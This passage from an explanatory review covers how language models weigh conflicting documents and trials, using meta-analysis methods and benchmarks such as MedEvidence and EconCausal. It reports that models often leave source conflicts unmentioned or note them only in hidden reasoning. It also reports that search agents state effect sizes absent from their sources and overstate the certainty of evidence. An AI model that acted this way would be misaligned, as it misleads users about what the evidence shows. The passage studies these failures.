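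The model's internal activity while it wrote the answer showed almost perfectly which document it was following. Pushing that activity in one direction raised how often the model chose the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and pushing it in the other lowered the rate to 32.2%. Whether the model would mention the conflict depended on a different, weaker signal that appeared before the reply began. Assefa and Cho then took 109 cases in which the model had not mentioned the conflict despite being asked to, and could not give either answer from memory. Adjusting its activity made it acknowledge the conflict in 46 of them. Choosing a source and disclosing the conflict therefore appear to be partly separate, at least in this very small model. A second small model, Gemma 3 1B, had a similar pair of signals, but Assefa and Cho did not test whether adjusting them would make it disclose conflicts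 more often.

Much larger models also leave conflicts unmentioned. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted something the model knew. The models mentioned the conflict in about a third of their multiple-choice replies. Gemini and two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so users who cannot read the reasoning would miss some of the conflicts these models noted. Models show a similar gap with conflicting instructions. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), they acknowledged that two instructions were incompatible in 72% of replies when asked directly, but in only 22% when carrying out the task.

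### When both sides are too many

Reporting both sides of a conflict is not always enough. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) grade answers on successive levels. An answer must cite at least two sources with separate origins, notice any conflict between its documents, and attribute each position to its source. To reach the top level, it must also weigh the sources' authority, recency and internal consistency.

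A correct answer can still fail the requirement that its sources have separate origins. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a correctness check, and 33.2% cited several pages with a single origin.

Whether to give both answers depends on the question as well as the documents. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born should get the birth dates of both the basketball player and the professor, but someone who asks when the basketball player was born needs only his. In one of the replies that Cattan and colleagues examined, a model presented two counts of visitors to the International Space Station, 258 and "over 260", as if the sources disagreed, when the first was an older count. A better reply gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified the other figures as earlier counts. No date or authority settles whether humans are fundamentally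 good, so a model should not pick a side on that question.

Conflicting research is harder to classify. Cattan and colleagues group it with conflicting opinions and expect a neutral summary, which is safe when the studies do conflict. But in their example about fasting and diabetes, one source reports weight loss and lower insulin needs in a few small studies of both type 1 and type 2, another recommends fasting for type 2 only, and a third advises people with diabetes against it. These sources differ in which patients they cover and possibly in whether they are weighing benefits or risks. A neutral summary that lists them as rival views would not help a patient with type 1 diabetes work out which one applies.

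## Six studies that disagree, and how moderator analysis explains them

The sources on fasting and diabetes covered different patients, but nothing in them showed whether that was why they disagreed. When the sources are studies that report numbers, a reader can test this kind of explanation. Statisticians combine the results of separate studies in a *meta-analysis*, and use a *moderator analysis* to test whether a difference between the studies, such as where they took place, could explain why their results differ.

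Suppose six studies measured how much a reading programme changes pupils' test scores. Four took place in towns (setting A) and two in remote villages (setting B).

| Setting | Effects reported |
|---|---|
| A, towns | 0.40, 0.35, 0.45, 0.40 |
| B, villages | −0.30, −0.20 |

Because each study tested a limited number of pupils, its estimate is likely to differ from the true effect by roughly 0.10, the standard error. A head teacher in another remote village asks an assistant whether to adopt the programme.

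### Counting and averaging

A vote count of the six studies gives four for "yes" and two for "no". McKenzie and Brennan (2024) accept counts of positive and negative results only as a fallback, for studies that report too little to combine in a better way. Their chapter, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, is in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of health research. A proper count also requires checking whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would give. Six fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 4 to 2 about 69% of the time, so this vote is no evidence of any effect.

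McKenzie and Brennan call it "unacceptable" to count only statistically significant results as successes. Suppose two studies both find an effect of 0.30, one with a standard error of 0.10 and the other with 0.20. Only the first is significant, so the count is one success and one failure, even though the two estimates are identical. They add that "most studies found" is also a vote count, usually with no stated rule. An assistant summarising search results can easily use the same phrase.

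Pooling takes the size of each effect into account. A *fixed-effect* meta-analysis calculates

pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

where yᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error, so precise studies count for more. Here every weight is 1 / 0.10² = 100, and the pooled effect is the plain average, 1.10 / 6 = +0.18. Its standard error is 1 / √600 = 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.26. The head teacher again gets a yes, and a confident one, although both village studies found that the programme lowered scores.

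The pooled figure also depends on where researchers worked. If there were twice as many village studies as town studies, with the same average effect in each setting, the pooled figure would be −0.03. If the four town studies were all reports of one trial, the figure would also be −0.03, and the vote would change to "no", 2 to 1.

### Measuring the disagreement

The fixed-effect interval assumes that all six studies estimate the same true effect. A statistic called Cochran's Q tests this:

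Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − pooled effect)²

Each term in Q compares a study's distance from the pooled effect with that study's standard error. If k studies differ only by chance, Q averages k − 1, its *degrees of freedom*. For the six studies, Q is 57.3 with 5 degrees of freedom. If they differed only by chance, Q would exceed 11.1 only one time in 20.

The I² statistic converts this into a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = (57.3 − 5) / 57.3 = 91%

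with negative values set to zero. It estimates how much of the variation in the results comes from real differences between the studies, which statisticians call *heterogeneity*, rather than from chance. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describe 75 to 100% as considerable, but they warn against relying on thresholds.

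I² measures the differences between studies relative to the studies' imprecision, so a high I² does not mean that the differences are large (Higgins and López-López, 2025, *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*). If all six effects and standard errors were ten times smaller, I² would still be 91%. If the effects stayed the same but each standard error were 0.30, I² would fall to 22%, so imprecise studies can hide a real conflict. I² also depends on the formula used. For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, Higgins and López-López got values from 47.4% to 94.2% by calculating it in different ways.

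A *random-effects* meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between studies. It assumes that the true effects vary around an average with variance τ², and changes the weights to

wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

The simplest method of estimating τ² gives 0.105, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. The average stays at +0.18 because the studies are equally precise, but its confidence interval widens to −0.09 to 0.45. A *prediction interval*, which estimates where the true effect in a similar new study would lie, runs from −0.72 to 1.09. That range is realistic but doesn't help the head teacher, because it includes both great harm and great benefit. Deeks and colleagues say random-effects models are mainly for heterogeneity that nobody can explain and do not replace looking for its cause.

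### Splitting the studies by setting

The town studies average +0.40 and the village studies −0.25. Splitting the studies also divides Q into two parts:

57.3 in total = 56.3 between settings + 1.0 within settings

The part within settings is 1.0, with 4 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would make it about 4, so there is no excess variation for a second feature to explain.

| Method | Answer for a village | 95% confidence interval |
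|---|---|---|
| Vote | Positive | None |
| Fixed-effect pooling | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Random-effects pooling | +0.18 | −0.09 to 0.45 |
| Split by setting | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.11 |

For a question about villages, the vote and both pooled estimates have the wrong sign.

*Meta-regression* does the same job with an equation, which Viechtbauer, López-López and colleagues (2015) set out in *A Comparison of Procedures to Test for Moderators in Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression Models*. With one moderator it is

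yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is 0 for a town and 1 for a village, β₀ is the effect in towns, and β₁ is the effect in villages minus the effect in towns. The term uᵢ is real variation that the setting does not explain, and eᵢ is chance error. The six studies give β₀ = 0.40 and β₁ = −0.65, so the estimated effect in a village is 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25. The moderator can also be a quantity, such as hours of teaching, and with enough studies the equation can include several moderators.

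Testing a moderator means checking whether β₁ differs from zero. Deeks and colleagues warn against testing each group separately and comparing which results are significant, since one group's result may be non-significant only because that group has less data.

### The same steps with documents

Someone reading conflicting web pages can follow the same steps. They notice that the sources differ by more than their imprecision explains, propose a feature that might account for the difference, test whether it does, and apply it to the case the question is about.

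The two dates for the *Titanic*'s sailing differ only in precision, so they don't conflict. Splitting the Michael Jordan pages by occupation separates the professor from the basketball player but leaves two birth years for the player, 1963 and 1998. This remaining disagreement is like a large Q within one group, and the reader still needs a reason to reject 1998.

A model can fail at any of these steps. GPT-5.4 failed at the last step in the binder scenarios, where it always identified the more reliable witness but seldom followed that witness.

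Testing an explanation is the hardest step of moderator analysis to apply to conflicting documents. Documents seldom come with standard errors, and a search may return only four or five relevant pages, too few to rule out most explanations. The reader can still check what else the explanation implies. If the date explains the conflict about the Sunday bus, other pages checked this month should also show no Sunday service.

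### Explanations that fit by chance

The six reading studies differ in more than their setting. They have different funders, class sizes and starting months, and a determined analyst can list many more features. Suppose the analyst lists 20 irrelevant yes/no features, and a coin flip decides whether each study has each one. Six flips have 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. Two of them separate the positive studies from the negative ones perfectly: yes for the first four and no for the other two, or the reverse. Each feature therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect split, and

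P(at least one of the 20 splits the studies perfectly) = 1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

Any feature that divides the studies the same way as setting would have the same Q between groups, 56.3. If the two village studies were the only ones that began in autumn, an assistant could attribute the disagreement to season and advise the head teacher to start in spring.

An ordinary significance test does not catch this, because it doesn't correct for how many features the analyst tried. The estimate of β₁ is 7.5 standard errors from zero, a gap that sampling error alone would produce less than once in a trillion times, but the starting season would pass the same test. Higgins and Thompson (2004) report in *Controlling the risk of spurious findings from meta-regression* that standard methods give far too many false positives when there are few studies, many candidate features and real heterogeneity.

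They recommend a *permutation test*, which shuffles the labels among the studies and counts how often the shuffled labels explain the results as well as the real ones. Two "village" labels can go on six studies in 15 ways, and only the actual arrangement gives a Q of 56.3. The p-value is 1/15, or about 0.07, so even a perfect split into four studies and two cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. In simulations by Viechtbauer and colleagues, the standard test usually gave too many false positives. Only the permutation test and one other method, which allows for uncertainty in the remaining heterogeneity, controlled the false-positive rate in every condition.

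Deeks and colleagues recommend choosing a small number of features before seeing the results. If the analyst names one feature in advance, the chance of a perfect split by luck is about 3% instead of 47%. This is hard to do strictly, because people who plan a review often already know some of the results. Deeks and colleagues also cite the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each feature. The example has only six, so a careful analyst would treat the setting as a hypothesis about why the studies disagree unless other evidence supported it.

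A plausible mechanism is one kind of support for a moderator. For example, the programme's books may be in the national language, which pupils speak at home in the towns but not in the villages. A date was enough to explain the conflict about the bus, but Deeks and colleagues consider the year of publication a poor explanation for differences between medical trials, because it is rarely informative in itself and prompts a search through everything else that changed over the years.

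A pattern can also be real but attributed to the wrong feature. In an example from Deeks and colleagues, the success of bone marrow transplants between siblings might vary with the donor's age, but probably only because the recipient's age matters and siblings tend to be close in age. In the reading studies, the difference between villages and towns may likewise reflect the language pupils speak at home. If so, and if the head teacher's pupils speak the national language, the town result is the better guide for that school. Knowing that a result depends on the setting is not enough to tell which new settings it applies to.

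New studies are the strongest check because they could not have influenced the choice of feature. An irrelevant feature that fits the first six studies has a 50% chance of fitting the next one. After three more studies, the chance that any of the 20 irrelevant features still fits perfectly drops from 47% to about 8%. A new study would be more useful if it ran the programme in both settings, because the two groups would then share a design and a research team.

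Deeks and colleagues add that treatments rarely help one group and harm another. Effects differ in size more often than in direction, so a claimed reversal needs more evidence.

### When the average is the better answer

Pooling is right for the four town studies. Their Q is 0.5 on 3 degrees of freedom, so they differ no more than expected by chance, and the gap between one study's 0.35 and another's 0.45 needs no other explanation. Their average has a standard error of 0.05, half that of any single study.

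Splitting has a cost, because the estimate for villages then depends on only two studies. Suppose the true effects in the two settings differ by d. The pooled estimate includes the towns, so it misses the village effect by two thirds of d on average, but it is more stable because it uses six studies. The expected squared errors are

pooling: (2d/3)² + 0.10²/6

splitting: 0.10²/2

Splitting the studies is more accurate than pooling them only when the difference, d, is above about 0.087. The estimated difference is 0.65, so the village studies should have a separate average.

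Some questions are about the average itself. If two thirds of a country's pupils live in towns, introducing the programme everywhere would change scores by about

2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × (−0.25) = +0.18

which matches the pooled figure. The ministry would still do better to leave out the villages. Deeks and colleagues make a similar point about the complaint that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges, which is reasonable for a question about fruit. A review can combine trials of different drugs to estimate the average effect of their class.

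### AI systems that run the analysis

An assistant with six studies in its context doesn't have to do these calculations itself. Some newer systems use language models to find and read the studies, and ordinary code to do the statistics. How models weigh trials without that help is a separate question.

One is AutoSynthesis, which Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) describe in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*. In July 2026 they asked it whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than other messages, mainly human-written ones. It found 28 records and extracted 20 results from eight studies, in about half an hour and for about $1.50. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The pooled effect was g = 0.143 in favour of the language models, and I² was 88.3%.

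The results differed by topic (p = 0.004). The language models' advantage was 0.331 for general persuasion, 0.182 for politics and −0.018 for health, so the pooled figure is misleading for a question about health messages. But topic explains the disagreement less fully than setting did in the reading studies. I² was still 85.9% among the health results, so they must differ for some other reason.

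AutoSynthesis has one of the safeguards built in, since a language model proposes three to six moderators before the search begins. That model may have learned some of the results in training, a problem human reviewers share. The topic would remain significant after a correction for the five moderators in the analysis. But eight studies are too few by the usual standard, and studies of different topics may differ in other ways.

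An earlier review by a human team, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (g = 0.02). No moderator was significant alone, but a statistical model that combined them accounted for 82% of the variance between studies. This is weak evidence, because a model with several moderators can easily fit 12 results from seven studies by chance.

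Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two pooled estimates as broadly similar because they differ by 0.123, which is within a tolerance of 0.20 taken from earlier research. That tolerance is too generous here, because an estimate of −0.15, with people clearly ahead, would also have counted as similar. The two reviews covered partly different studies, and AutoSynthesis mistakenly included one that measured which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them.

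A language model can also help group studies before anyone analyses their results. Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026), in *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, worked with 58 studies that compared the IQ of children born very early with that of children born at term. They repeatedly gave a model one study and asked which of two others was more like it in patients and methods. They used 1,160 of these judgments to place the studies on a map and divide them into three clusters.

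In one cluster of 15 studies, τ² was 0.06, compared with 0.11 for all 58. In the other two clusters it was 0.15 and 0.11, so the grouping explained little there. Grouping studies by similarity makes it harder for researchers to choose a feature just because it fits the results. But clustering doesn't show which shared characteristic matters, and a doctor would need to know that to apply the finding to a particular child.

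*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest of these automated analyses. It searches for new experiments on people working with generative AI and updates its estimates on a schedule. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Many of these results share an experiment with other results, so its statistical model groups them by experiment instead of treating each as independent evidence.

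People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). I² was above 92% for both comparisons, so neither average is much help in predicting the result in a particular workplace.

Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI was better than the people at the task, when people and AI divided the work, and when the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues report low p-values for these differences but call them descriptive. They tested each of these features in a separate regression without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. For instance, experiments that divided the work may also have used different tasks.

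The link with the AI's relative strength has a further problem, because the score of people working alone determines both whether the AI counts as stronger and how much its help appears to add. If the people in one experiment happened to do badly, the AI would look stronger and its help would look more valuable, even if neither was true. Deeks and colleagues describe the same problem in medical reviews that compare a treatment's effect with the risk in the untreated group. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test the patterns they found.

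## Clinical trials and the systematic reviews that weigh them

Systems like AutoSynthesis do the arithmetic in code, but someone who pastes six trial reports into an assistant and asks whether a drug works relies on the model to weigh them. *Systematic reviews* in medicine provide a good check on how well it does this. In these reviews, experts gather the studies on a question, judge their quality and state a conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies that reviewers had used and scored the models on whether they reached the reviewers' conclusion.

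### MedEvidence

Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Every question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and a model must choose one of five answers:

- *Higher*, *lower* or *no difference*.
- *Uncertain effect*: the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion.
- *Insufficient data*: no study had enough data on the comparison to analyse.

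The models read each study's abstract, or the full paper if that was free to reuse. Annotators kept a question only if studies with usable figures carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis, so the models had most of the evidence behind each conclusion.

DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Both models date from 2025 or earlier. Models given extra training on medical text did no better than the general models they were built from, and most did worse. The scores are slightly too low because the scoring program required an exact match. In one case, it marked DeepSeek V3 wrong for putting the correct answer, "lower", in bold.

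Many errors had nothing to do with conflict, since no model reached 60% even on questions with a single study. One such study tested methylphenidate for fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly with the drug and by a smaller, non-significant amount with the placebo. All 24 models missed the reviewers' answer of "no difference", and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. The reviewers had compared the two improvements directly. The Cochrane handbook warns against the mistake of checking each group for significance separately when comparing subgroups.

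### Whether the models count trials

Polzak and colleagues also measured how many of the studies behind each question agreed with the review. They had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from one study at a time, and counted a study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the reviewers'. When given all the studies together, DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time if every study agreed with the review and 41.21% of the time if none did.

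This pattern suggests that the models count trials. A model that sides with the majority of trials will do well or badly depending on whether most of them point to the right answer. Reviewers can depart from the majority because they pool the numbers and discount poor studies. One review of antibiotics before breast cancer surgery included seven trials. DeepSeek V3's answer cited two that found significantly fewer infections and three that found no significant difference. A count of significant results favours "no difference", but the reviewers concluded that antibiotics lower the infection rate, and 22 of the 24 models missed that conclusion.

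But a model that only counted would score zero, not 41%, because when none of the single-study answers is right, the majority answer can't be right either. DeepSeek V3 must sometimes have combined the studies in another way, or read a study differently when it appeared alongside others.

The gap between 92% and 41% also has explanations other than counting. For one, the measure is partly circular because the same model judged the studies and took the test. When a question has only one study, judging agreement and answering the question are almost the same task, so the model will usually judge that the study agrees exactly when it gets the question right.

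Some answers are also harder to reach from individual papers. A trial's abstract usually reports a result and rarely concludes that the effect is uncertain. So when the reviewers answered "uncertain effect", probably few of the studies agreed with them, and every model did badly on these questions. The prompt listed the five answers without defining them, which may be why models often confused "uncertain effect" with "no difference".

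A matched comparison could distinguish between these explanations by splitting one large trial into several small ones while keeping the question and the pooled result the same. A model that pools results should give the same answer, but one that counts trials might change its answer.

DeepSeek V3 got the antibiotics question right, and it suggested that the benefit "may depend on the type of breast surgery", although the reviewers had reported no moderator. The model seems to have found a difference between the trials and offered it as the explanation without testing whether it accounted for the results.

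### Scepticism towards weak studies

Cochrane reviewers grade the certainty of their evidence from high to very low. The models matched the reviewers less often as certainty fell, which Polzak and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific scepticism.

One trial compared daily Covid tests with ten days of self-isolation for people exposed at school. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval included both benefit and harm. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but mentioned neither problem and answered "no difference". It also used the figures for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

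DeepSeek V3's answers were sometimes sceptical without prompting. In a trial of feeding checks for 87 premature babies, two in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. DeepSeek V3 cited the small numbers and answered "uncertain effect", the only one of the 24 models to do so. Its answers could also be too cautious. Three trials of a device that closes a hole in the heart found no significant reduction in strokes in their main analyses, and the reviewers concluded that there was no difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one trial had a significant result in a secondary analysis, while 16 of the other models gave the same answer as the reviewers.

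Polzak and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane author. For each paper, the model summarised the design and patients and assigned a grade from a table that ranked randomised trials above cohort studies and expert opinion. It then answered from its summaries. Accuracy was still lower when the evidence was less certain. The prompt helped the five weakest models but reduced DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%.

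This doesn't show that thinking about quality is harmful, because the prompt also made the model answer from its own summaries, without the papers. The table was also a poor guide to these questions. Cochrane reviews of treatments rely mainly on randomised trials, so the table's ranking by study design can't separate most of the studies, and the table has no entry for missing test results.

Models can judge a trial's quality more harshly than people do. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system for assessing *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct distorted its result. Working alone, the model rated 101 of 276 trials as high risk, while human raters rated 47 that way. This resembles the message-thread experiment, where models criticised every claim they reviewed separately but trusted the analyst when they combined sources. However, it would be a recognition–use gap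 only if the model had identified the right trials, and the much higher total suggests that it flagged many sound ones.

### What models already know about the answer

Cochrane reviews are widely read, so a model may have learned their conclusions in training. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this by asking GPT-5 8,530 questions about Cochrane reviews without giving it any documents. It chose correctly between "yes", "no" and "not enough evidence" 67.8% of the time, but always answering "yes" would have scored 61%. Accuracy rose from 59.1% for reviews with fewer than ten citations to 79.1% for those with more than a hundred.

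GPT-5 seems to remember well-known conclusions better than obscure ones. Memory could also have helped the models in MedEvidence, whose reviews date from 2014 to 2024, because a model that remembers a review's conclusion doesn't need to weigh the trials.

Memory also matters in *MedMeta*, where Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked seven models from 2025 to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses. Three models graded the results from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 3.17, when it searched a collection of abstracts. It scored 2.90, only 0.27 lower, when given just the title and a procedure for reasoning in steps. The evidence helped weaker models more. Gemma 27B, for example, rose from 1.77 to 2.58 when it received the right abstracts.

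In another version, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All seven models scored about 1, lower than when they had only the title. Ha and colleagues conclude that the models cannot identify and reject false evidence. That is too strong, because the abstracts no longer contained the original findings, so a faithful summary was bound to score badly. The test created a conflict between context and memory, and it doesn't measure how a model treats one bad trial among several good ones. Reversing two abstracts in a meta-analysis of eleven, the median number, would test that better.

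### Newer models that find their own trials

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, reduced the problem of memory by using 268 Cochrane reviews published after their main models' training data ended. The agents had to search the web for studies, and software blocked the reviews themselves. A model then split each agent's conclusion into single facts and compared them with the review:

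precision = (share of the agent's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the agent covers

The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the review supports 60% of an agent's facts and contradicts 10%, precision is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. If the agent covers 40% of the review's conclusion, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 2 × 0.54 × 0.40 / (0.54 + 0.40) = 0.46.

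The best of the eight main systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.411, so newer models are better at this but still far from the reviewers, whose own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers.

An agent loses precision for a true statement that the review does not include, and two doctors who labelled a sample of facts agreed on only 69% of the precision labels. Contradictions are more serious, and depending on the system, 45 to 84% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

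Most of the failures came from weighing the evidence rather than finding it. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs and found errors of synthesis in 18. These errors included reporting effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources and overstating the strength of evidence that the review called "very uncertain". Six logs had errors in searching for or selecting studies. The sample is small, but the finding matches the trouble that the 2025 models had with "uncertain effect".

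### Several papers from one trial

A large trial often produces several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of particular patients or longer follow-up. They can all be worth reading, but a reviewer counts them as one study because they come from the same trial. Treating two of them as separate trials makes the evidence look more precise than it is. A result with a standard error of 0.10 would appear to have one of 0.10 / √2 ≈ 0.07.

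Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models make this mistake. One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraines. The model starts with the main report of STRIVE, a trial that found that the drug worked. The possible additions are a later paper that reanalyses STRIVE's data and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial.

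When shown both additions and asked directly which one added independent evidence, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts, five with each paper listed first. In a separate request, the model saw only one addition and filled in a form assessing the evidence for the drug as a whole, with a field for independent corroboration. When the addition was the second STRIVE paper, GPT-5.5 marked the evidence as independently corroborated in all five attempts.

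GPT-5.5 did the same in two other cases, about an asthma drug and a kidney drug. But in all 45 attempts across nine cases, it correctly treated an exact repeat, or no addition at all, as adding nothing new. It was misled only when the second paper had a different title and different content, whereas models in the social media test gave too much weight to an identical post.

Krishna and colleagues call this a gap between recognition and aggregation, but only the direct question explained that a later paper on the same trial is not independent. The form did not define independent corroboration, so GPT-5.5 may have interpreted it to include any separate publication. The kidney case supports this explanation, because GPT-5.5 stopped making the error when the prompt stated that papers from the same trial can add detail but not independent support. The small model Qwen3-4B still made the error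 in all five attempts, even with this rule in the prompt.

In two later cases, on early HIV treatment and lung cancer, the researchers showed the trial identifiers and told the models to group papers by trial before combining them. In each case, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still counted the independent trial every time. The instruction removed the error for Ministral-3-8B in the lung cancer case, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made it in every attempt with or without the instruction.

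The study is very small, with 14 cases, only five of which test this error in isolation. Repeating the same prompt five times shows how stable an answer is, but it doesn't add cases. The researchers also measured the entry on the form rather than the strength of the conclusion, so it is unclear how much the error would change what a doctor reads. The result does show that a model can recognise a second paper from the same trial and still miscount the trials, and that spelling out the rule is an easy precaution.

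### Weighting trials by their patients

Independent trials can also involve different patients. In the same study, GPT-5.5 handled a simple case of this correctly. The claim was about giving the cancer drug olaparib after a patient's first course of treatment, and the added paper reported a benefit in patients whose cancer had returned. The model disregarded that paper in all five attempts.

A doctor may not want to discard such a trial altogether. Zhao, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis*, describe EligMeta, a system that gives more weight to trials whose patients resemble the ones the question is about. The user names a target trial. A language model compares its entry criteria with those of the other trials and writes penalty rules for the differences, such as 0.7 points for a trial limited to women with ovarian cancer when the target is pancreatic cancer. Ordinary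 code then applies the rules, turns each trial's total penalty into a weight w and calculates

pooled risk ratio = Σ wᵢ(aᵢn₀ᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(cᵢn₁ᵢ / nᵢ)

Trial i has nᵢ patients in total. The outcome occurred in aᵢ of the n₁ᵢ patients on the drug and cᵢ of the n₀ᵢ on placebo. With equal weights, this is a standard way to pool trials.

The question in the worked example is how much olaparib increases the risk of vomiting, and the target is a pancreatic cancer trial. The last two columns give each trial's share of the pooled result.

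| Patients | Risk ratio | Standard share | Share with EligMeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer (2019) | 1.32 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Newly diagnosed ovarian cancer (2018) | 2.74 | 31.7% | 20.5% |
| Relapsed ovarian cancer (2014) | 2.25 | 23.2% | 24.4% |
| Relapsed ovarian cancer (2017) | 1.95 | 31.5% | 20.4% |

The pooled risk ratio falls from 2.18 to 1.97. The weights account for two moderators, the patients' disease and their earlier treatment. Readers can inspect the rules, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rules, penalties and settings may influence the result, and they recommend checking how the estimate changes under different settings.

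But EligMeta assumes that these differences matter without testing whether they do. For the four vomiting results, Cochran's Q is about 3.1 with 3 degrees of freedom, so the trials differ no more than chance would predict. The same was true of the four town studies of the reading programme, where the plain average was the better answer. A difference in cancer type could greatly affect survival but barely affect vomiting, yet none of the five penalty rules mentions the outcome.

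The example also appears to contain a mistake. The largest penalty, 0.9, is for trials that required several earlier courses of platinum chemotherapy. If the penalties simply add up, the total of 2.8 for the newly diagnosed patients must include this penalty and the total of 1.8 for the relapsed patients in the 2014 trial cannot, which seems backwards. Moving the penalty to the 2014 trial would raise the pooled ratio only to about 2.0, but experts are supposed to be able to catch this kind of error by reading the rules.

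The reported confidence interval is harder to accept. It narrows from 1.71–2.79 to 1.76–2.20, although giving more weight to the smallest trial should make the estimate less precise. Judging by the four trials' own intervals, even the most precise weighting would give an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 around 1.97.

A reader who wants only directly relevant evidence could use the pancreatic cancer trial alone. Its risk ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.74, too wide to say whether the drug causes vomiting in these patients. EligMeta is a compromise between that and full pooling, and the compromise can fail when an effect changes direction. A penalty of 2.8 reduces a trial's weight to about a quarter of the target's. If the six reading studies had equal standard errors and each town study counted a quarter as much as a village study, the estimate for a village would be

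(2 × (−0.25) + 4 × 0.25 × 0.40) / (2 + 4 × 0.25) = −0.03

The head teacher would learn that the programme makes little difference, whereas the village studies alone gave −0.25.

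## Economic findings that reverse from one setting to another

Published economic findings can change direction between settings, like the invented reading programme that raises scores in towns and lowers them in villages. *EconCausal* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether a language model allows for this. The researchers show a model what one study found, describe the setting of another study on much the same question, and ask for the direction of the effect there. They look for *over-transfer*, the error of carrying a finding over to a setting where it does not hold. They released the benchmark in October 2025 and rebuilt much of it in October 2026, and the later results are more informative.

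### From 2,595 papers to 415 pairs

The raw material was 5,006 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini listed the causal claims in each paper three times, and a claim stayed only if it appeared in at least two of the lists. Each claim has a treatment, an outcome and one of four signs:

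- *Positive* or *negative*: the treatment significantly raises or lowers the outcome.
- *None*: the study found no statistically significant effect.
- *Mixed*: the effect differs between groups or specifications. China's rural land reform of 1978–84, for instance, affected child mortality differently for boys and girls.

A description of up to 100 words gives the place, period and institutions but not the result. Three other models then scored every claim on six criteria. This filter removed 27.3% of the claims, leaving 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors, two of whom are among the benchmark's authors, rated a sample of 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those the filter had kept. They rarely objected to the sign, which matters most for this test.

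Two findings could be paired only if one paper cited the other and the papers shared a subject code. From 67,128 candidate pairs, software selected the tenth with the most similar wording. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the treatments, the outcomes and the relationship between them were economically comparable, and was instructed to ignore differences in country, period and institutions. This left 415 pairs, in which the two studies report the same sign in 291 cases and different signs in 124.

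The matching is fairly loose. A slightly stricter threshold would leave only 170 pairs, and the next one only 17. However, accuracy on pairs with different signs stayed well below overall accuracy at all three thresholds, so poor matches are unlikely to explain the main result. Three economists also judged ten candidate pairs, and their majority agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna on eight.

### Government spending and output

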